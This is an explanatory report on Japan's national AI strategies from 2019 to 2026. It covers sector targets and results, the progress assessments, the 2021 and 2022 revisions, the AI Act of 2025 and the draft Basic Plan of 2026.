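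AI systems met the two FY2030 goals about seven years early. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and added voice conversations in September 2023. By then anyone with a subscription could ask it questions on almost any subject or brainstorm aloud with it. This met the strategy's request for systems that could give people new ideas through brainstorming or small talk, although ChatGPT's answers were often wrong. Reliability remained a research problem, and in 2025 NICT was working on ways to check language models' output against the web.

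The strategy had divided conversation into separate problems, such as extracting knowledge from text, following context and modelling a speaker's motives. The breakthrough came from training increasingly large models on more and more text, which improved all these abilities together. NICT had several of the necessary components early. By spring 2021 it had trained a language model on 350 gigabytes of Japanese web text, used such a model to improve a service that answered questions using six billion web pages, and released software for training models too large for a single processor.

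The strategy's goal for explainable AI was that people would be able to understand the basis of a deep learning system's judgements by FY2025, which ended in March 2026. There was progress on particular applications, such as an AI announced by Japan's national agricultural research institute that could give reasons for its judgements. In 2021 the core centres planned joint research on explainability, but the Cabinet Office reported in April 2023 that work was still going on field by field. Meanwhile, the models grew much larger, and the general problem became harder.

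The target date for interpretation came closest to being well judged. By 2021, roughly as planned, NICT had reached practical accuracy in translating short sentences, one at a time, in 12 languages. Simultaneous interpretation is harder because the system has to start translating before the speaker has finished, and in Japanese the verb usually comes last. The communications ministry began a five-year research programme in FY2020, and the government wanted to use the results at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. Abroad, Meta released a research model at the end of 2023 that translated speech with a delay of about two seconds, and in 2025 Google and Apple brought live translation to video calls and earphones. The strategy's goal was "practical levels" in every field from chat to academic papers, but it set no test for this, so it is hard to say whether anyone fully met the deadline.

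Deadlines suited work that the government could fund and that used a known method, such as doubling a computer's capacity, but they were a poor guide when success depended on a discovery. The ministries were supposed to review the timetable every year, which was sensible, but they could not use these reviews to predict which line of research would suddenly make the others obsolete.

### Why the plan chose "real-world industry"

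Japanese firms already had a large presence in physical industries, which is partly why the strategy put them ahead of e-commerce and social media. Another reason was the hope that competition over data from factories, farms and hospitals had only just begun.

The strategy also warned of a danger in this choice. Profits were shifting from equipment to the services that ran on it, and a Japanese manufacturer that only improved its machines could end up supplying terminals for another company's platform. The strategy therefore called for Japan to build its own services on shared data systems. A common design, or architecture, would let systems from different fields work together. Japan had a critical shortage of people who could design one, so in May 2020 the government set up a centre for the purpose, which had a staff of about 60 by spring 2021.

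The five priority sectors were health and long-term care, agriculture, national resilience (infrastructure and disasters), transport and logistics, and smart cities. The ministers chose them because of Japan's social problems, such as the shortage of carers and farmers and the frequent disasters. This choice fits awkwardly with the argument about industrial strength, because that argument is strongest for manufacturing, which the government added only later. AI Strategy 2019 predicted that services developed for these problems would also sell abroad, but it gave no evidence of demand.

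### Targets and results in the five sectors

According to the Cabinet Office's 2021 summary, ministries had carried out 43 of the 44 measures for putting AI to use that were due in FY2020. In the same document, officials conceded that the strategy's effects were not yet sufficiently noticeable. Both could be true because "on schedule" usually meant that a ministry had held a trial, built a system or published a guideline.

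#### Health: reading medical images

By FY2021 three ministries were to develop and evaluate AI equipment that helps doctors interpret medical images, and to prepare for its wider use. Such systems learn from large numbers of images that specialists have labelled. Six medical societies and the National Institute of Informatics built a shared cloud platform with labelling tools for this purpose. Parliament amended the law on medical devices in 2019, and approval rules suited to AI took effect in September 2020.

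At least one product reached patients, a diagnostic support system that came out of research by the communications ministry. It won regulatory approval in January 2020 and went on sale that May. Data remained an obstacle, and in 2023 the health ministry was only starting research for guidelines on processing scans and surgical videos under privacy law.

All this was meant to reduce the burden on medical staff. Neither the 2021 tables nor the 2023 report has a figure for time saved or for the number of hospitals using such equipment.

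#### Agriculture: data on almost every farm

The strategy set a target for almost all "business farmers" (roughly, the farms that the government expects to sustain the industry) to use data in their work by 2025. The main tool was WAGRI, a platform through which companies can obtain agricultural data and build services for farmers. By spring 2021 it carried market data and was linked to a fertiliser registration system and a national livestock database. It also offered a program that identifies major pests and diseases of tomatoes, strawberries, aubergines and cucumbers from photographs.

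In FY2020 the agriculture ministry ran smart farming trials in 148 districts. First-year results from 69 of them showed that working hours fell for many crops, including rice, but that the machines were expensive unless farmers used them over a large enough area or shared them. In a separate project, researchers put more than 100 moisture sensors in greenhouses at seven sites and detected the condensation that precedes powdery mildew, which existing sensors had missed.

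Trials on selected farms cannot show what most farmers do. In April 2023 the Cabinet Office reported that the government was still pursuing the 2025 target, but did not say what share of farmers used data. The strategy also did not define "utilizing data", so a farmer who keeps records on a phone might count the same as one who runs a fully automated greenhouse.

#### Infrastructure: new inspection technology

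Infrastructure had the clearest numerical target. Of the bodies that manage facilities such as bridges and tunnels, 20% were to have introduced new technology, including AI and big data, by 2020, and all were to have done so by 2030. The Promotion Council reported in 2021 that progress was ahead of plan, at about 35%.

That figure, however, is for the end of March 2019, more than two months before the ministers adopted the strategy. The share had already passed the 2020 target when they set it, so the strategy cannot have caused the result. From 35%, the share would have to rise by about six percentage points a year to reach 100% in 2030. The figure also covers new technology of every kind, so it could include managers who use no AI.

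The land ministry built a data platform that by March 2021 combined about 80,000 records of public structures and 140,000 of ground conditions on one map. By 2023 the ministry had also opened a basic database of road inspections to the public. In a related project, after the floods of July 2020, a satellite system supplied ministries with maps of the flooded areas in about half a day, down from about five days previously.

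#### Transport: automated driving and accidents

The transport objective, which had no target date, was to reduce accidents caused by human factors to zero. The nearest dated measure was a data system, due in FY2020, to support Level 2 driving on ordinary roads and Level 4 on motorways. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching. At Level 4 the car drives itself within its permitted conditions and needs no human backup.

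When ministries reported on this measure in 2021, the motorway goal had become "Level 3 or higher". They judged that they had met it because they had defined the data that cars would need, such as the state of traffic signals. Researchers also developed a way to measure how well drivers take back control, and a display to help them do it. The changed goal matters for the safety objective because a Level 3 car still depends on a person who may not be paying attention.

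The government had built part of the foundation. The progress tables give no accident figures for this objective, and the 2023 report does not mention automated driving, so these documents do not show whether that work prevented any accidents.

#### Smart cities: a shared architecture

The strategy called for a common architecture so that cities could exchange data and reuse each other's software. The government completed the first version in FY2019 and a system for regular review a year later, both on schedule. It then required projects to use the architecture to qualify for its smart city funding, and about 90 projects received support in FY2020. A guidebook for local governments followed in spring 2021.

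The government also set a target of 100 regions with a shared city data system and services by FY2025. The 90 projects do not show how close the government came to this target, because a project can nominally follow the architecture without exchanging data with another city. In 2021, the Promotion Council rated the work of linking the ministries' data platforms as only partly complete and moved its deadline from FY2020 to FY2023.

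The same difficulty affects the platforms for the other sectors. WAGRI, the medical image cloud, the infrastructure map and a port logistics system called Cyber Port each collect data for one field. To connect them, a government research programme developed CADDE, open-source software that lets users find data in another field, agree terms and obtain the data securely. The programme released two versions by March 2021, and an industry association planned to start a service in April 2023. The Cabinet Office's report from April 2023 confirms that the software was public but gives no figures for how much data users had exchanged through it.

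## The 2021 and 2022 revisions and what replaced them

In 2020 and again in 2021, officials classified each initiative that had come due as either on schedule or wholly or partly unfinished. They counted 77 of the 89 initiatives due in FY2019 as on schedule, and 154 of the 171 due in FY2020. The Cabinet Office published the figures for each field in June 2021.

| Field | On schedule, FY2019 | On schedule, FY2020 |
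|---|---|---|
| Education | 27 of 31 (87%) | 58 of 63 (92%) |
| Research and development | 11 of 16 (69%) | 33 of 35 (94%) |
| Social implementation | 24 of 26 (92%) | 43 of 44 (98%) |
| Data infrastructure | 8 of 9 (89%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Digital government and small firms | 3 of 3 (100%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Ethics and other | 4 of 4 (100%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Total | 77 of 89 (87%) | 154 of 171 (90%) |

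Some of these percentages are based on very few initiatives. The fall from 100% to 60% in digital government and small firms, for example, comes from four unfinished initiatives. The count also weights every initiative equally, regardless of size.

In AI Strategy 2021, the Promotion Council agreed that nearly everything was going to plan, but said people could not yet fully feel the effects on skills, industrial competitiveness, society or research. The council pointed out that some effects take time, but the progress assessment covers only whether ministries carried out their measures. By spring 2021, one subsidy scheme had put educational software into 4,303 schools, and an online AI course had drawn 732 participants. Neither figure shows whether pupils learned more or companies became more productive.

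### The 2021 revision

Ministers approved AI Strategy 2021 on 11 June 2021, exactly two years after the original. It was one of five items at a 20-minute meeting, and the Promotion Council's minutes record no objections. Much of the text repeats that of 2019, with each initiative labelled as continued, updated or new. The 2021 revision was a stopgap from the start, because at the same meeting the Chief Cabinet Secretary, Katsunobu Kato, ordered a new strategy by the end of the year, citing rapid developments abroad in security and ethics.

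Its main addition responded to the pandemic, which had exposed what the drafters called an "unbelievable" delay in digitisation in government and business. Many of the problems had little to do with AI. It was unclear who owned various kinds of data, and offices still passed information on paper. A model that forecasts infections is of little use if case reports arrive on paper. In May 2021 parliament had passed six digital reform laws, which provided for a Digital Agency to be set up that September. The government also planned a shared cloud service and common systems for local governments.

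The council responded with Strategic Objective 0, which called for Japan to build the organisation and technology to protect lives and property as far as possible in pandemics and large disasters, and a way to keep both running properly. The council had in mind further pandemics, an earthquake under Tokyo or along the Nankai Trough off the Pacific coast, and stronger typhoons and floods. Ministries were to pursue the objective as far as they could through existing programmes in FY2021 and consider new ones from FY2022.

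The revision also made manufacturing a sixth priority sector. One aim was to develop AI that could record skilled workers' experience and intuition, so that factories could use this knowledge and pass it on. Adding manufacturing brought the priority sectors closer to the plan's industrial argument.

The 2021 revision, written 17 months before ChatGPT appeared, named Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT language models as examples of a major breakthrough in its account of what had changed since 2019. The strategic objectives did not build on this, and the new material in them is about disasters and digitisation.

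### AI Strategy 2022

A group under Hiroaki Kitano, a main author of the 2019 plan, drafted the new strategy. The Promotion Council adopted it as AI Strategy 2022 on 22 April 2022, nearly four months after Kato's deadline. Officials drafted the English version with TexTra, a translation system from NICT, one of the core centres.

The Government of Japan's *AI Strategy 2022* (2022) keeps all five strategic objectives and turns Objective 0 into three aims.

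The main tool for national resilience would be digital twins, live computer models of territory and infrastructure. Sensors and robots would connect each model to the real place. Officials could use the models to predict disasters, limit damage, direct the response and plan reconstruction. The strategy also proposed digital twins for city planning, business services and the protection of civilians during an armed attack. A separate measure would link Japanese data platforms with foreign ones, such as India Stack, so that companies could expand abroad more easily and keep working if a disaster struck at home.

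Under "planetary resilience", the strategy covered food supply, electricity grids, flood prediction, recycling and biodiversity. It compared this work to terraforming, the remaking of a planet. The measures were more modest, and included analysing data from a greenhouse gas satellite and making biodiversity easier to map.

**Responsible AI.** AI systems and the platforms beneath them should be explainable and secure, and should protect privacy. One method is federated learning, which trains a model on data held in several places without gathering it in one place.

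Some of the drafters expressed doubts at their meeting in February 2022, according to the minutes. One member said that ministries were adapting existing projects to fit the strategy, and that the plan would be stronger if they started from its objectives. The measure on foreign data links still read only "under adjustment". Another member said that Japanese discussions of responsible AI tended to focus on explainability and give little attention to fairness and inclusiveness. Officials replied that an international meeting in Japan later that year would cover those subjects. The final text discusses bias and ethical design, but its specific targets for responsible AI cover only explainability and cybersecurity.

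#### Three assumptions to drop

The drafters believed that attitudes were holding back the use of AI in Japan, and asked readers to give up three assumptions.

The first mistaken belief was that AI replaces human work. The drafters argued that most jobs need broad judgement or allow no errors, so a company that looks only for complete replacement will find few uses for AI. They said people should expect to work with AI instead. The second was that only engineers can understand AI. The drafters argued that a manager can learn from other companies' experience and buy an existing product. The third was that everything depends on having enough data beforehand. They argued that a company could start a service, collect data as people used it, and improve the AI with that data, which would attract more use.

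The advice about engineers has aged best, since within a year millions of people who could not program were using ChatGPT. The advice on human work looks more dated, because by June 2026 the government itself was describing AI that could run entire operations autonomously. The data loop is sound in principle, but it favours companies that already have users, which in online services were often American.

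#### Five goals for wider use

The strategy sets five goals for bringing AI into wider use:

1. make AI more reliable;
2. improve the data available for it;
3. secure skilled people, share technical information and review the rules on data;
4. increase the use of AI in government;
5. combine AI with fields in which Japan is strong.

The Cabinet Office's summary links the first goal to a view that Japanese users do not adopt AI because they expect too much of it. For the fifth goal, the strategy names drug discovery, materials science, food, tourism and anime.

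None of the five goals includes a number. The 2019 education targets stayed in place, but the productivity target became vaguer. The 2021 text had repeated the figure of over 6% growth a year. The 2022 version keeps the comparison with other countries but omits the rate and the ten-year period.

#### The April 2023 progress report

A year later the Cabinet Office reported steady progress towards every goal, this time using short written judgements instead of a completion rate. It was least satisfied with digital twins, which still had "much room" for expansion and acceleration. Ministries had prototypes and separate databases but had made little progress in combining them.

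Government use of AI was growing gradually. The health ministry was collecting data for a tool to help officials judge the urgency of child abuse cases, and planned to introduce it nationwide in FY2024. The defence ministry had hired outside experts to advise on adopting AI. Plans for national institutes to share technical information with companies were still vague. The report does not mention ChatGPT, which had been released five months earlier.

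### How little the 2022 text contains on governance

The strategy covered how to control AI in much less depth than how to spread it. *Norms in New Technological Domains* (Ichikawa 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the share of sentences about AI governance in four official texts. The share was 2.5% in AI Strategy 2022, against 24% in the British strategy of 2021, 26% on the American government's AI website and 65% in a European white paper of 2020.

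The comparison is rough. The European paper was mainly about regulating AI, so its high share is unsurprising, and a website is a different kind of text from a strategy. The British document is the fairest comparison, and its share is still almost ten times Japan's.

Ichikawa also gives the best defence of the government, that Japan dealt with governance in separate documents. The communications ministry published guidelines for AI research in 2017 and for AI use in 2019, the year of the Social Principles. In January 2022, three months before the new strategy, the economy ministry issued guidelines on putting AI principles into practice. All of these were "soft law", rules that companies follow voluntarily. The low share shows that governance was marginal to the plan that gave ministries their tasks and deadlines, but given these other documents, it is poor evidence that officials ignored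 the subject.

Ichikawa thinks soft law can work in Japan because most companies there accept official guidance, but concedes that guidelines often fail to reach small firms and that malicious users will ignore them.

### The change of course after ChatGPT

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party set up a project team on AI in February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT. In March, less than a year after ministers had adopted the strategy he helped to draft, Kitano told the team that something comparable to the invention of the combustion engine, the semiconductor or the internet was happening at explosive speed.

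The team's draft *AI White Paper* (2023) called for a new national strategy. The government had no plans for an "AI Strategy 2023" and intended to give AI one chapter in its general innovation strategy, which the team thought inadequate. Japanese authors had submitted only 1.5% of the papers at a leading computer vision conference the year before, compared with 45% for Chinese authors and 21% for American authors. About 21% of Japanese companies used AI, compared with 44% in the United States.

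For the short term, the team recommended building on foreign models, because most of the experts it consulted doubted that Japan could soon produce a competitive one alone. It also wanted more computing power, more Japanese text for training, and government pilot projects. For training people, it proposed only continuing the measures in AI Strategy 2022. Its largest departure from earlier policy was on regulation. It asked the government to consider laws against serious human rights violations, threats to national security and interference in democracy, and warned that a regulatory system wholly unlike those of Europe and the United States would eventually harm Japan more than it helped.

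In May 2023 the government created the AI Strategy Council, an expert body. As Ichikawa recounts, the council quickly published a summary of the issues, in which it focused on the risks of generative AI but still preferred voluntary measures. In June it told the communications and economy ministries to merge and update their guidelines. The resulting AI Guidelines for Business appeared in April 2024.

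Japan also chaired the G7, a group of large democracies, in 2023. After the summit in Hiroshima, the members began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced an international code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code is voluntary, and the Japanese guidelines follow it. Ichikawa argues that Japan used the process to seek rules under which different national systems could work together, because it could neither set technical standards through market power, as the United States could, nor lead their development, as the European Union did.

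### The AI Act and the Basic Plan

In February 2024 the ruling party's team proposed a law that would require developers of advanced AI to notify the government and report to it. Ichikawa suspects the main motive was to avoid criticism that Japan's laws were inadequate if such systems caused trouble somewhere in the world. The bill the Cabinet approved a year later was much milder.

The AI Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) is a basic law, a type of Japanese statute that sets out general policy and responsibilities. It created an AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of all ministers and headed by the prime minister, and requires an AI Basic Plan. The government may investigate cases in which AI infringes people's rights and give companies guidance and advice, but the Act has no penalties. The Cabinet Office explains that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many people were anxious about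 its risks. The law took full effect on 1 September 2025.

The Cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. This gave it firmer legal standing than AI Strategy 2019, which was only a decision of the Promotion Council. The plan was meant to help with a shrinking population, low domestic investment and stagnant wages, and to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". Government staff were to set the example, and 180,000 of them have access to a generative AI service called GENAI.

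#### The revision of 2026

Officials published a new draft only six months later. Their main reason was the spread of AI agents, which plan tasks, carry them out and check the results themselves. They also admitted that, by 2025, Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in the use of AI and in private investment. Cyberattacks were another concern. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that the drafters had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, and that the government would seek Cabinet approval after a public consultation.

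The AI Strategic Headquarters settled the draft of the second plan on 10 July 2026, leaving only the Cabinet's approval. According to the prime minister's office, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi also announced a review of the AI Act so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI, and promised to recruit outside technical experts. Ichikawa had partly blamed the repeated rewriting of Japan's AI strategies on a lack of expertise in the Cabinet Office, which relied on staff lent by other ministries for short periods.

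Further changes are likely. On 22 October the Chief Cabinet Secretary, Minoru Kihara, launched another body, the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council. In his closing statement, he set a year-end deadline for an interim report on what an AI-based government, economy and daily life should look like in 2030. Work on governance would follow, and then revisions of the related plans.

The review of the Act may end Japan's reliance on soft law for the most powerful systems. A working group discussed a first draft on 11 November, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Act Review* (2026). Companies offering AI above a certain level of performance would be legally required to take safety measures and report to the government. The government could issue recommendations and then orders backed by penalties.

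### What survives from 2019

The June draft of the Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) shows how much of the old strategy remains in the new framework. The entries below on the parts that were dropped refer to the draft's chapters on aims and principles.

| AI Strategy 2019 | Draft Basic Plan, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Social Principles as the foundation | Kept, as the goal of the first of four principles |
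| "Real-world industry" | Kept as "physical AI", which acts through machines, and "vertical AI", built for one field |
| AI for social problems such as ageing | Kept, with more emphasis on labour shortages |
| Ministries named for each measure | Kept, with a symbol for the lead ministry |
| A sustainable and diverse society as an objective | Reduced to an emphasis on equal access to AI |
| Society 5.0 as the overall vision | Gone; the new vision is an economy and government rebuilt around AI |
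| Numbered strategic objectives | Replaced by four policies: use AI, create it, make it trustworthy and work alongside it |
| Yearly numbers of people to train | Gone, although the education ministry still uses them |
| The comparison of labour productivity | Gone |

Strategic Objective 0, added in 2021, is also no longer at the top. Disaster management now appears in a list of government uses, alongside defence, cybersecurity, fire services and policing.

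In 2019 the ministers put education and research first, as the foundation for later use. The new plan instead starts by having people try AI at work, discover what it cannot yet do for them, and so show developers what to build. This is close to the loop that Kitano's group recommended in 2022. The plan also contains a concern largely absent in 2019, that Japan could become too dependent on one foreign country or company for its AI.

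Officials are now looking for better ways to measure results. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Government AI Panel Presents a Draft Picture of 2030* (2026) reports that on 26 October an expert panel discussed working groups on the Act and on indicators. The panel also saw figures for generative AI use by industry, including 8.9% in medicine, long-term care and welfare, and 12.4% in logistics and transport. Both have been priority sectors since 2019.
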